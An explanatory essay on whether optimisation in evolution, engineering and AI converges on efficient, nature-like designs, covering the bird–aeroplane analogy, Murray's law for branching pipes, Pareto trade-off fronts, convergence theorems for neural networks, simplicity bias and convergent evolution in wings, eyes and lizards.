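# Do optimised systems converge on efficient, natural-looking designs? Evidence from evolution, engineering and AI

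## The claim and the comparison between birds and aeroplanes

Natural selection and engineering both try out designs and keep the better ones. Engineers increasingly leave this work to computer programs that adjust a design millions of times to improve a score. Some writers conclude that these processes should produce similar results, and that mature technology, including artificial intelligence, will come to have the efficient, well-fitted forms of animals and brains. The AI theorist Steve Omohundro made a related argument, that self-improving agents will tend to use their resources efficiently. The usual reply is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine need not resemble the natural solution to the same problem. AI researchers have debated versions of that reply since at least the 1960s.

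### Three versions of the claim

The general version of the claim is that strong optimisation of any kind leads to efficient, natural-looking designs. The Technium's *Undetectable Technology* quotes its boldest statement, by the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from Nature." Schroeder wanted to explain why astronomers find no trace of alien civilisations. In practice, searching for aliens means searching for waste, such as stray heat, light and radio signals. If old civilisations have stopped wasting anything, their machines no longer stand out from the landscape. The only evidence for this is that astronomers have found no such waste, which would also be the case if there were no alien civilisations.

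In *The evolution of airplanes*, Bejan, Charles and Lorente (2014) offer a general version of the claim, supported by data. They treat aircraft, animals and river basins as one phenomenon under the constructal law, a proposed principle that anything that flows or moves changes over time towards easier movement. They start with a single part of a vehicle, such as a duct. A wider duct resists the flow less, which saves fuel, but it also weighs more, and the vehicle burns fuel to carry it. The best size is somewhere in between, and it grows with the vehicle. The same trade-off applies to hearts and lungs. Among jet aircraft, they found that engine mass in tons is about 0.13 × *M*^0.83, where *M* is the mass of the whole aircraft, and they compare this with the way heart and muscle mass rise with body mass in animals. This is a claim about proportions rather than appearance, and the same paper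 reports that aeroplanes are coming to look more like each other but no more like birds than before.

A more cautious version of the claim is that designs come to resemble nature's when they share nature's objective and constraints. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, makes the case with aircraft. Airliner designers are not aiming for bird-level flight, and airliners beat birds on speed, range and cargo. But engineers who wanted a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study birds closely. Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, applies the same idea to neural networks. Often only a few of the endless ways to compress data work well, so networks that learn in a similar enough environment should arrive at brain-like solutions.

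The conditional version of the claim can be made trivially true by adding enough constraints. If the matching constraints include muscle, feathers and hatching from an egg, almost the only possible design is a bird. The claim is informative only where a short list of constraints is enough to produce the resemblance.

Sceptics think the resemblance is mostly accident or copying. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that where artificial neural networks handle tasks as brains do, the likeness comes from their designers' decisions and is not evidence of a common underlying mechanism. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes was harsher in 1968. He wrote that animals and machines use different materials and work on different principles, and that engineers who looked to animals for ideas "have usually been misled", giving the flapping flying machine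 as an example (quoted on AZ Quotes).

### The terms

A driver choosing a route to work illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *objective* is the quantity that a design process raises or lowers, in this case the minutes from front door to desk. A *constraint* is anything that limits which designs are possible or practical, such as a river with one bridge. The *search process* is the procedure that finds the design. This driver tries a different road each morning for a month and keeps the quickest.

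Suppose a neighbour settles on the same road without discussing it with the first driver. This is *convergence*, in which separate processes arrive at similar solutions without copying each other or inheriting the solution from a common source. If both drivers follow the same navigation app, the match has a *shared origin* and doesn't show whether the road is good. Common descent, copying, and training on the same data all count as shared origin.

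The distinction weakens some of the evidence. *Physicists and engineers decide how to analyze evolution* (2014), a reply to Bejan and his co-authors on the evolutionary biology blog The Panda's Thumb, points out that aircraft makers borrow features from one another. Points on a graph of aircraft are therefore not independent trials, although the ordinary statistics for a trend line assume that they are. Related animal species raise the same difficulty because they inherit their proportions from common ancestors. The scaling rule may still hold, but designers and evolving lineages arrived at it independently far fewer times than there are points on the graph.

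*Efficiency* is useful output per unit of a specified resource. A small car goes further on a litre of fuel than a bus does, but a full bus carries more passenger-kilometres per litre, so which vehicle is more efficient depends on which output matters. The human body turns only 20–25% of its metabolic energy into external mechanical work, according to Do the Math's *Inexhaustible Flows?* (2024), which is low compared with an electric motor. But people also need energy to stay warm and think, so the rest is not wasted. If the resource is kilograms of minerals instead of food, the figure becomes about 70 watts per kilogram, which *Inexhaustible Flows?* compares with the figure for solar panels.

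"Natural-looking" means resembling a living thing's solution at some stated level of description. It is a separate property from efficiency, and flight has examples of each without the other. *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, mentions a United States patent from the turn of the twentieth century for a flying suit whose wing linkages were covered with feathers. The suit's only notable feature was its resemblance to a bird. Successive models of airliner burn less fuel per seat, yet they have no feathers and don't flap. Sometimes the two properties occur together. For very small flying machines, *Biological Engineering* (2025) reports that flapping wings modelled on animals now offer better precision and energy efficiency.

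### Four levels of description

Whether an aeroplane resembles a bird depends on the level of comparison. The table compares them at four levels and adds a blimp, an airship kept aloft by lighter-than-air gas, because blimps later became part of the argument.

| Level of description | Bird | Aeroplane | Blimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Gravity and the laws of fluid motion | The same | The same |
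| Working principle: what holds it up | Lift from a wing moving through air | The same | Buoyancy of a light gas |
| Mechanism: what drives it forward | Muscles flap the wings, which give lift and thrust together | An engine with a propeller or jet; the fixed wings only lift | An engine with a propeller |
| Outward appearance | Wings, tail, slender body, feathers | Wings, tail, slender body, metal skin | Rounded bag with fins |

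Obeying the same physical laws is weak evidence of convergence, since a falling brick obeys the same laws as a swallow. Similar appearance is also weak evidence, because superficial features such as a beak can be added to anything. The middle two rows are more informative, and there the results are mixed. The aeroplane shares its lifting principle with the bird but its means of propulsion with the blimp.

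Even the shared wing is awkward evidence for convergence, because accounts of its origin differ. Hayes and Ford say that the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, was not discovered in nature, because real bird wings are too complicated and flexible to suggest it. Experimenters found it with artificial flyers, and people could recognise a gull's wing as an example only after theory had explained it. If so, the airfoil is a good case of convergence. But *Biological Engineering* credits Leonardo da Vinci with noting, in a 1505 manuscript on the flight of birds, how much a curved wing section matters for lift. Hayes and Ford themselves add that the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal based wings and tails on bird anatomy. The most famous example in the debate is therefore not a clean test of convergence, because the aeroplane's wing derives at least partly from the bird's.

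### How AI researchers have used the comparison

Hayes and Ford used flight to attack the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Applied to flight, they said, the test would demand a machine that nobody could tell from a bird by the way it flew. They thought it made sense for early imitators to copy as much of the bird as possible, even the beak, when nobody knew how birds stayed up, if only to learn which parts mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers and others set functional goals. The Wrights solved power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering one at a time, with unbirdlike aids such as box kites and launch catapults.

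The best-known version of the point comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write in the introduction to their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded once people stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautics textbooks do not set out to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they can "fool even other pigeons". The passage advises studying underlying principles rather than duplicating an example. This leaves room to learn from nature, because aerodynamics applies to birds as well. Hayes and Ford explicitly state that the theory covers air flowing over both metal and feathered wings. *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a reply to the philosopher John Searle that was written earlier but went online that year, likewise calls for AI to resemble aerodynamics, with general laws of intelligence that apply to both people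 and machines.

On the discussion forum LessWrong, the user ai dan argues that an aeroplane is still more like a bird than like a blimp. This conflicts less with Russell and Norvig than it seems to. ai dan compares the dispute over whether AI is more like a brain or an algorithm to the one over whether planes are more like birds or blimps, and sides with brains and birds. In support, ai dan stresses that the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds, built simple models of lift from what they saw, and then tested the models in wind tunnels. Engineers can study birds without imitating them, and the post is about the working principle, while Russell and Norvig's remark about pigeons is about mechanism and appearance.

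*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) uses birds and jets to answer the suggestion that language models explain human language. Both move through the air, it observes, yet nobody infers from the jet that birds burn jet fuel. The comparison concerns mechanism, and at that level the two look very different. This is a sound objection to inferring an animal's mechanism from a machine's, but it leaves open whether the animal and the machine share a principle, as birds and jets do.

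Other contributors dispute the choice of objective. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), a commentary by Dileep George of the company Vicarious AI, imagines a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down a formula to score flight, and ends up with a catapult. The catapult gets things into the air, but George argues that the formula left out most of what people wanted from flying, and that recent successes in AI might be leaving out most of what people want from intelligence. The article he was commenting on, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) by Brenden Lake and colleagues, quotes Russell and Norvig's line on the Wrights and accepts that building AI that isn't modelled on human thought is perfectly reasonable. It recommends reverse-engineering people mainly for tasks that people excel at.

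The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that constraints on animals explain why brains are efficient. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, restrict the animal's movement and make birth harder, so natural selection would favour a compact, energy-efficient brain even if a simple, wasteful one could think just as well. The efficiency of brains is therefore almost no evidence that an engineer needs to match it. Kokotajlo adds that aeroplanes never needed anything near a bird's energy efficiency to be useful. This weakens the general version of the claim, since a designer with cheap power may never face the pressure that made the natural design efficient, but it doesn't weaken the conditional version.

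The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the comparison furthest, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, around 2020. He likens AI research from 1956 onwards to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the arrival of a light, strong engine. In his analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon. No refinement of the aeroplane will get there, because the trip takes a rocket, which works on different principles. Brooks says he held this belief about AI before he found the analogy, which limits what the analogy can prove. It illustrates what it would mean for current AI to have the wrong working principle, but gives no independent reason to think that it does.

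*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) is a more recent restatement, which concludes that AI systems need not think like humans, "at least not in all respects". Human thought is shaped by slow neurons, limited memory and a tight energy budget, and Banerjee asks why a machine without those limits should keep the habits they produce. This reverses the conditional version of the claim, since it expects different constraints to lead to different designs. Banerjee also concedes that the analogy may mislead, because well-understood physical laws govern flight, whereas intelligence is bound up with goals, values and contexts. The difference matters because engineers can use aerodynamics to work out that an aeroplane needs the airfoil but not the feathers. Nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to sort the parts of a brain in that way, so each side can claim that the features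 it favours are the essential ones.

Researchers who compare networks with brains have begun to separate the levels. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes likeness in structure (layers, connections, units), in training (learning through experience) and in computational principles. A network can match a brain on one of these but not the others. Even where they match, the origin of the likeness still matters. Hammond cites leading models' training on vast amounts of human writing in favour of brain-like AI. By the definitions above, that writing gives the models a shared origin with the brains that produced it, so a likeness that came from the text is not convergence.

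## Theory: when optimisation leaves one solution and when it leaves many

Whether separate design processes arrive at similar designs depends on how many good designs there are and which of them each process can reach. Biologists picture both with a fitness landscape, a map of every possible design on which neighbouring designs differ by one small change, such as a slightly longer beak. The height of the ground at each point is the design's fitness, which is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring or, for a machine, its score on the objective. Svensson (2023) credits the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson with a version of this landscape for physical traits, which Russell Lande later combined with the statistics of plant and animal breeding.

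A search process that accepts only small improvements climbs until it reaches a local optimum, where no neighbouring design is better. The global optimum is the highest point on the whole landscape. If the landscape has a single hill with one peak, every search ends there. If there are many hills, the outcome depends on the starting point and on chance early steps, which is called contingency. A hill can also have a broad flat top, where different searches stop at different but equally good designs. Strong optimisation therefore leads to convergence only if good solutions are few or the search keeps finding the same ones. Natural selection has difficulty crossing a valley to a higher hill because every generation on the way has to survive, whereas an engineer can sometimes start again from scratch.

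### Trade-off fronts

Most designs have to perform more than one task. A beak that cracks large seeds well is clumsy at picking out insects, so no beak is best at everything. Engineers and economists deal with this by discarding any design that some other design beats at every task. The remaining designs form the trade-off front, or Pareto front, where a design can improve at one task only by getting worse at another. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* (2015) contrasts this with a fitness landscape that has a single peak. Each task has its own peak, and the habitat determines how much each task counts towards fitness.

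In 2012 Shoval and colleagues worked out what shape the front should have. They assumed that each task has one best design, its archetype, and that performance falls with distance from the archetype. With two tasks, any design off the straight line between the archetypes is farther from both than the nearest point on the line is, so it performs worse at both tasks and selection should remove it. With three tasks the remaining designs form a triangle, and with four they form a tetrahedron. In general, as *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) explains, a surviving design is a weighted average of the archetypes, however many traits biologists measure.

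Two species can both be on the Pareto front and look quite different, because the tasks differ in importance between their habitats. A lack of resemblance therefore doesn't show that either species is poorly optimised. Optimisation rules out most possible forms but still allows more than one.

It is also risky to infer optimisation from a triangle in the data. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang simulated 100 traits drifting at random through a family tree of 100 species, with no adaptation. The standard software found a statistically significant Pareto front in 75 of 100 runs. When they made all the species equally unrelated, the false fronts disappeared, so shared ancestry had produced them.

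*Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, by Adler, Tendler and colleagues from the group behind the method, rejects the criticism. It introduces a stricter test that shuffles traits only between closely related species, and reports that the published triangles for ammonite shells and for mammalian body mass and lifespan passed. It also points to the history of the ammonites, extinct molluscs with coiled shells. Mass extinctions reduced them to five genera about 359 million years ago and to two about 252 million years ago, and each time the descendants spread out to fill the same triangle. This is better evidence than the triangle alone, because the missing shapes had to evolve again. But the survivors inherited the ammonite way of growing a shell, which may have limited the available shapes whatever selection favoured.

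### Sizing a pipe

The landscape for a pipe's width can be drawn as a single graph. As with the aircraft duct, extra width makes the flow easier but has a drawback, which here is the upkeep of the additional fluid. The physiologist Cecil Murray published the calculation for blood vessels in 1926, and *A generalized optimization principle for asymmetric branching in fluidic networks* (2016) describes the trade-off as follows.

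Take one metre of pipe with radius *r*, carrying a flow *Q*. When the flow is smooth, or laminar, the pressure needed to drive it is proportional to *Q*/*r*⁴. Pumping power is pressure times flow, so it equals *aQ*²/*r*⁴, where *a* depends on the viscosity of the fluid. Upkeep is proportional to volume, which gives *br*². The total cost is

*W* = *aQ*²/*r*⁴ + *br*².

At the cheapest radius, a tiny change in *r* makes no difference to *W*, so the derivative is zero:

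−4*aQ*²/*r*⁵ + 2*br* = 0, which gives *r*⁶ = 2*aQ*²/*b*, and so *Q* = √(*b*/2*a*) × *r*³.

Flow should grow as the cube of the radius. This is Murray's law, which *The role of vascular complexity on optimal junction exponents* (2021) derives by the same differentiation. If a pipe forks into two equal branches, each carries half the flow, so each branch's radius should be 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times the parent's.

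There is only one optimum here, and any search that reduces cost step by step will find it. Small departures from it add little to the cost. At the best radius, pumping costs half as much as upkeep, so a pipe 10% too wide costs about 3% more than the best one, while a pipe of half the best radius costs five and a half times as much. Theory therefore predicts that evolved and engineered pipes will cluster around the optimum, with some scatter where the pressure to reduce cost is weak.

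The relation between flow and radius depends on the type of flow. In a rough pipe with turbulent flow, the driving pressure is proportional to *Q*²/*r*⁵, so the pumping power is *aQ*³/*r*⁵. Setting the derivative to zero gives *r*⁷ = 5*aQ*³/2*b*, so *Q* grows as *r*^(7/3). For a wire carrying a current *I*, the loss is heat, *aI*²/*r*², and the upkeep term represents the metal. The derivative gives *r*⁴ = *aI*²/*b*, so *I* grows as *r*². The table compares the three cases at a fork with two equal branches.

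| What flows | Cost per metre | Best relation | Branch radius ÷ parent radius | Total cross-section after the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, smooth flow | *aQ*²/*r*⁴ + *br*² | *Q* ∝ *r*³ | 0.79 | 26% larger |
| Fluid, turbulent flow in a rough pipe | *aQ*³/*r*⁵ + *br*² | *Q* ∝ *r*^(7/3) | 0.74 | 10% larger |
| Electric current | *aI*²/*r*² + *br*² | *I* ∝ *r*² | 0.71 | Unchanged |

In *Universal Murray's law for optimised fluid transport in synthetic structures*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2024) derived a general formula that yields all three exponents by minimising the network's total resistance for a fixed volume instead of adding up two costs. The formula also covers channels that are not round and turbulent flow in smooth pipes, where the exponent is 17/7. They tested it for smooth flow in graphene oxide aerogels, which are extremely light, porous solids, and transport was best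 where the formula predicted. The optimum is thus a property of flow in channels rather than of living tissue. The aerogels are not a case of convergence, though, because the team designed them with the law in mind.

One principle, minimising the energy needed to drive a flow plus the upkeep of its channel, produces three different forms. A steel pipe and an artery with the same kind of flow and the same kind of upkeep should fork in the same proportions, while a wire should fork differently from both. Someone who compared only the shapes might conclude that the wire and the artery followed different principles. This example illustrates the conditional version of the claim with only two constraints, how the flow resists being driven and what needs upkeep.

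The second item, upkeep, matters as much as the first. *Extension of Murray's law using a non-Newtonian model of blood flow* (2009) notes that the exponent for smooth flow falls from 3 to 2.5 if upkeep depends on the vessel's surface area instead of its volume. Zhou and colleagues also obtain 2.5, for gas diffusing through pores so narrow that the molecules mostly hit the walls. An engineer who measured 2.5 in an unfamiliar network could not tell from the exponent alone which of these causes produced it.

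Real arteries present the same difficulty. Taylor, Saxton and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of Murray's law in the coronary arterial circulation*, pooled 18 studies of the arteries that supply the heart in humans and other mammals. The average exponent was 2.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.54, which excludes Murray's 3. The average is close to 7/3, but this doesn't prove turbulence, because a model by Huo and Kassab also gives 7/3. Their model minimises energy over the whole tree of vessels downstream instead of one fork at a time, and Taylor and colleagues regard it as the best match. Results varied widely between studies, and vessel size seems to be part of the reason. *Generalized blood vessel models for magnetic nanoparticle-based oncology* (2026) reports exponents of 2.0 to 2.3 in large arteries near the heart and about 3 in arteries thinner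 than a tenth of a millimetre. This evidence is reasonably consistent with cost minimisation, but Murray's particular list of costs fits only the smallest vessels.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Nobody can draw the landscape of a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so theorists have looked for conditions under which there must be few solutions. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, according to which a harder task has fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions will be more alike. There are countless ways for a network to judge whether a photograph is bright or dark, but there should be far fewer ways to tell apart a thousand kinds of object at any angle and in any light. Cao and Yamins presented the principle informally, without defining difficulty or counting solutions.

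In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn a version of it into theorems. They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. The simplest kind, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero.

They define two grades of likeness. The networks have *weak alignment* at a layer if one fixed set of weighted sums and shifts converts A's activity into B's for every input in the task. They have *strong alignment* if each unit in A has a partner in B that differs from it at most by a scale factor. Suppose one unit in A tracks how much wider than average an object is, and another tracks how much taller. In B, one unit tracks the sum of these two numbers and another tracks their difference. A's numbers can be computed from B's, so the networks are weakly aligned, but they are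 not strongly aligned because no unit in B corresponds to a single unit in A.

The nonlinearity then puts a kink in A's output where width crosses its average, and in B's where width plus height crosses zero. Adding and rescaling cannot move a kink, so they can no longer convert one network's activity into the other's. If the networks are weakly aligned at the next layer too, their units must have matched.

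The argument works only for kinks that make a difference. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis *used* if the task's inputs push the unit to both sides of zero and the next layer gives it some weight. They then measure difficulty by *m*(ε), the smallest number of used axes with which a network of that architecture can bring its error down to ε. If A solves the task that well, has *d* units in the layer, and has exact weak alignment with B at this layer and the next, then

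share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ *m*(ε)/*d*.

For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% of the units must match. If the task needs only 50, the theorem guarantees matches for only 5% of the units, although more may match. Difficulty here means the minimum number of units needed to do the task, so a puzzle that most people can't solve counts as easy if a handful of units can solve it.

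Real networks never match exactly, so a second version of the theorem subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty also depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any standard architecture.

The theorems so far assume weak alignment at two consecutive layers, but don't explain why separately trained networks would have any. The second set of theorems addresses this. Yamins and Nayebi show that, under certain conditions, two networks that match at their last layer must also match at the layer before it, because the nonlinear step would otherwise have turned the earlier mismatch into a mismatch at the end. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends strong alignment back through the network. They call this "zippering", after a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues observed in 2025 in copies of an image classifier trained from different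 random starting points. The copies were close to weak alignment before each nonlinearity, diverged after it, and came together again by the next layer, like the teeth of a zip.

One obstacle was the null network, a stack of layers that transforms its input but eventually returns it unchanged. Inserting such a stack near the start of one network and near the end of another would leave their outputs in agreement but make the layers in between differ. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, such cases are either impossible or vanishingly rare among all settings of the weights.

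### What the theorems assume

Minimality is the most demanding assumption. Yamins and Nayebi argue that trained networks may use a fair share of their units, since layers are narrow compared with the variety of images or text they handle, and language models still predict better when they are made larger. These arguments are indirect, and nobody has yet measured *m*(ε)/*d* in a large model. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring it by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. They speculate that evolution favours minimality in brains because spare neurons use energy. If that's right, efficiency is one of the causes of convergence, because a network without spare units can differ less from other networks. If brains carry a lot of redundancy, the zippering theorems don't apply to them.

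The zippering result also assumes that the networks' final layers already match. Two classifiers with the same labels nearly meet this condition, but a brain and a classifier come much less close, since no animal evolved to sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. The theorems don't cover similarities between networks trained on different tasks, such as one on images and one on text. When the match is only approximate, the guarantee can weaken quickly with depth, because the possible error is multiplied by some factor at each layer back towards the input. If that factor were 2, the *squared* error, which the formula uses, could be about a million times larger after ten layers.

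Architecture matters too. Yamins and Nayebi state the main theorems for networks of equal depth with the same simple nonlinearity, and extend them to unequal depths and widths where the layers can be paired up. In transformers, the design behind current language models, they find that individual units should match inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not in the residual stream, the running total that connects the layers. Real neurons are more complicated than any of these units. Exceptions are rare among randomly chosen weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random and might produce exceptions more often. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but they have not ruled it out.

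Their conclusion that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable therefore goes further than the proofs, which establish convergence only for minimal solutions to hard tasks. The most direct support they cite is a 2025 experiment by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. As the tasks became harder, networks trained from different starting points grew more alike in how their activity unfolded over time, but less alike in their weights. Different sets of weights could therefore produce similar computations, so whether the networks converged depends on whether one compares their activity or their weights.

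Another argument is based on compression rather than difficulty. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, suppose that a system with limited resources has to predict a world whose conditions keep changing. A shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, saves resources but fails when a cow appears on a beach. Each such exception requires extra memory or adds error, so in a varied enough world it is more efficient to represent what stays the same. Brains and networks should then come to represent the same stable features. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge a simpler explanation, that brains and networks look alike because they share images, tasks and built-in structure. To test between the two explanations, they propose holding data and architecture fixed while varying the changes in conditions that a network is exposed to.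 If similarity to the brain depends only on accuracy at the task, the result would favour the simpler explanation. Their account is harder to test where brains and networks differ, because they treat sparse activity in brains and dense activity in networks as different points on the same trade-off front.

### When simple forms are just easier to find

In all these arguments, convergence results from a shortage of good solutions. But searches can also converge when good solutions are plentiful, if some are much easier to find by chance. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that this explains much of the symmetry in biology.

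Mutations alter genes, and development turns the genes into a body. Many different genomes produce the same form, and some forms have vastly more genomes than others. Johnston and colleagues explain why with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with *M* keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in *M*^1000. If the keyboard is connected to a computer, a monkey can get 0101… by typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to 1 in *M*^21. A symmetrical body resembles the repetitive string. One set of instructions serves for several parts, so the rest of the genome can vary freely without spoiling the result. In mathematical form, the probability *P* that a random genome yields a form *p* obeys

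*P*(*p*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*p*) − *b*),

where *K*(*p*) is approximately the length of the shortest description of the form, and *a* and *b* are constants for the system in question (unrelated to those in the pipe calculation). Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor.

They tested the idea with simulated evolution of polyominoes, flat shapes made of square tiles that stick together at their edges. Fitness depended only on the number of tiles and was highest at 16. All 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit, so the fitness landscape had an enormous flat summit. Only 17 of these shapes, about a millionth of the total, look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up around 30% of the shapes that evolution settled on. Selection cannot explain this symmetry, only why the shapes had 16 tiles. The team also generated 100 million genomes at random, with no selection,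 and the shapes that were common in that sample were the ones that evolution favoured.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Among protein complexes with six parts, the common arrangements are simple and highly symmetrical. RNA molecules 30 letters long have about three million possible folding patterns, but only 17,603 appear in the database of natural RNA that Johnston and colleagues used. A pattern's frequency in the database has a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Selection may still have played a part, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge for RNA. They attribute the very close numerical match between proteins and polyominoes partly to chance, and they expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on very many genes.

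The same explanation may apply to artificial networks. Johnston and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights mostly computed simple functions, and ordinary training found those functions with similar probabilities. Two trained networks might therefore agree because simple solutions occupy most of the space of possible weights, rather than because the task excluded all other solutions.

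### Telling bias from efficiency

A symmetrical or simple design is weak evidence of efficiency until someone has checked how often it would arise by chance. The most direct check, used for the polyominoes, is to generate designs at random, without selection, and see which are common. If evolved designs occur at the same frequencies as random ones, efficiency adds little to the explanation. Selection is the better explanation if a design is rare among random ones, performs better than its neighbours and still evolves repeatedly. For neural networks, the equivalent would be to compare trained networks with random ones that solve the same task.

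Another test is to change how the energy needed for flow and upkeep depends on vessel size, while leaving the rules of construction alone. Simplicity bias could explain why vessels repeat one rule at every fork, such as "make the branches a fixed fraction of the parent's width", but it gives no reason to prefer 0.79 to 0.6, because the rule is short whatever the fraction is. Minimising energy use does give a reason, and it also predicts that the fraction will shift when the flow becomes turbulent or when upkeep depends on surface area instead of volume. Both explanations can be true of the same network of vessels, with simplicity bias explaining the repeated rule and energy use explaining the fraction.

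In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), a response to a comment on asymmetry in the brain, Johnston and his co-authors predict that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should usually make a structure simpler. The first prediction is a poor test, because a lineage that starts out simple has little room to change except towards complexity. The second is better, because experimenters can cause mutations and count the results. The reply cites teeth and leaves as cases that fit. It also accepts that asymmetry can be useful, and notes that even protein complexes are slightly asymmetric, partly because perfect symmetry would strain the chemical bonds between their parts.

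Researchers have not settled how far the bias extends beyond molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) finds it in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program grows from a few numerical genes as a simplified model of development. But according to the paper, clear evidence will be harder to obtain for real developing organisms, because biologists have far less data on them than on RNA or proteins, and the relation between their genes and form is much harder to compute.

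## Biological evolution: repeated outcomes and unrepeated ones

Natural selection has acted on separate lineages for hundreds of millions of years, under the same physics and often in similar habitats. When separate lineages evolve similar traits, biologists call this convergent evolution. The famous cases vary considerably in how deep the similarity goes and in how much of it the lineages inherited from a common ancestor.

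### Wings, eyes and lizards

Powered flight has evolved four times. All four groups stay up on lift from their wings and propel themselves in broadly the same way, by flapping, but their wings differ in structure.

| Flier | Wing surface | What holds it out | What the wing evolved from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Thin sheet of the same material as the outer skeleton | Stiff veins | Outgrowths of the body, of disputed origin |
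| Pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles) | Skin | One enormously long finger | Front leg |
| Birds | Feathers | Forearm and a fused hand | Front leg |
| Bats | Skin | Four long fingers | Front leg |

Pterosaurs, birds and bats inherited their front legs, bone for bone, from a four-legged ancestor, so their use of an arm as a wing is partly due to shared origin. Insects are a better test of convergence because they had no such limb to convert. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) ask whether all these wings are convergent or are divergent ways of doing the same job, and consider any dividing line somewhat arbitrary. It is less arbitrary once the level of comparison is fixed, because the wings converged on the same working principle but differ in construction.

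The camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid. Their last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot. The optics match closely. Fish and squid both have a ball-shaped lens that is dense in the middle and gradually less dense towards the edge, which gives a sharp image where a uniform ball would give a blurred one. Few other designs would work under water, where the curved front of an eye hardly bends light. However, the two groups' lenses are made of different proteins, their light-sensitive cells are of different types, and their retinas are wired in opposite directions.

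Eyes did not evolve from nothing each time, because flies, mice and octopuses inherited light-sensitive pigments and a gene called Pax6 from a common ancestor. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on the fruit fly's version of Pax6 in the legs, wings and antennae of flies, and eyes grew there. The mouse version worked too, but the eyes that grew were fly eyes. Pax6 therefore starts eye-building, and the animal's other genes determine what sort of eye results. The animals did not inherit the lens from their common ancestor, so their optics are still a case of convergence.

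Anoles, a group of small tree lizards, show a more detailed match. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, species that live low on tree trunks have long legs and those that live on twigs have short ones. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues used DNA to work out the family tree and found that the same type had mostly evolved separately on different islands. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* describes the leg and tail lengths as adaptations to particular habitats. Blount and colleagues report experimental evidence that supports this explanation, in which lizards that had to live on narrow perches evolved shorter limbs.

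The anoles match in appearance as well as in principle, but they all started with much the same body, genes and way of growing. Their resemblance is therefore evidence about which legs suit an anole on a twig, not about how tree-dwelling animals in general should look. Even with this shared start, the match is incomplete, since Cuba has large, slow, snail-eating anoles with no counterpart on the other three islands.

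Closer relatives also tend to evolve similar traits through changes in the same genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed published cases in animals, plants and yeasts and found that similar traits had often arisen through independent mutations in the same genes. This probably happens less often than the published cases suggest, because geneticists tend to look first at genes already linked to the trait.

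### Gould against Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued for contingency in *Wonderful Life* (1989), using the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit of sea animals about 500 million years old. Their body plans seemed to him more varied than those of all animals alive today. Most of those lineages died out. Gould saw nothing in the survivors' anatomy that would have let anyone predict their survival, so he thought luck had played a large part. Because every later animal descends from the survivors, a different set would have led to different animals, though selection would still have made them well adapted. Gould called this thought experiment "replaying life's tape" and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear a second time.

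Gould never defined contingency exactly, and Blount and colleagues follow the philosopher John Beatty in separating two meanings. Sometimes Gould meant that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, and sometimes that a small change to an early event would alter everything after it. Testing the two ideas requires different experiments.

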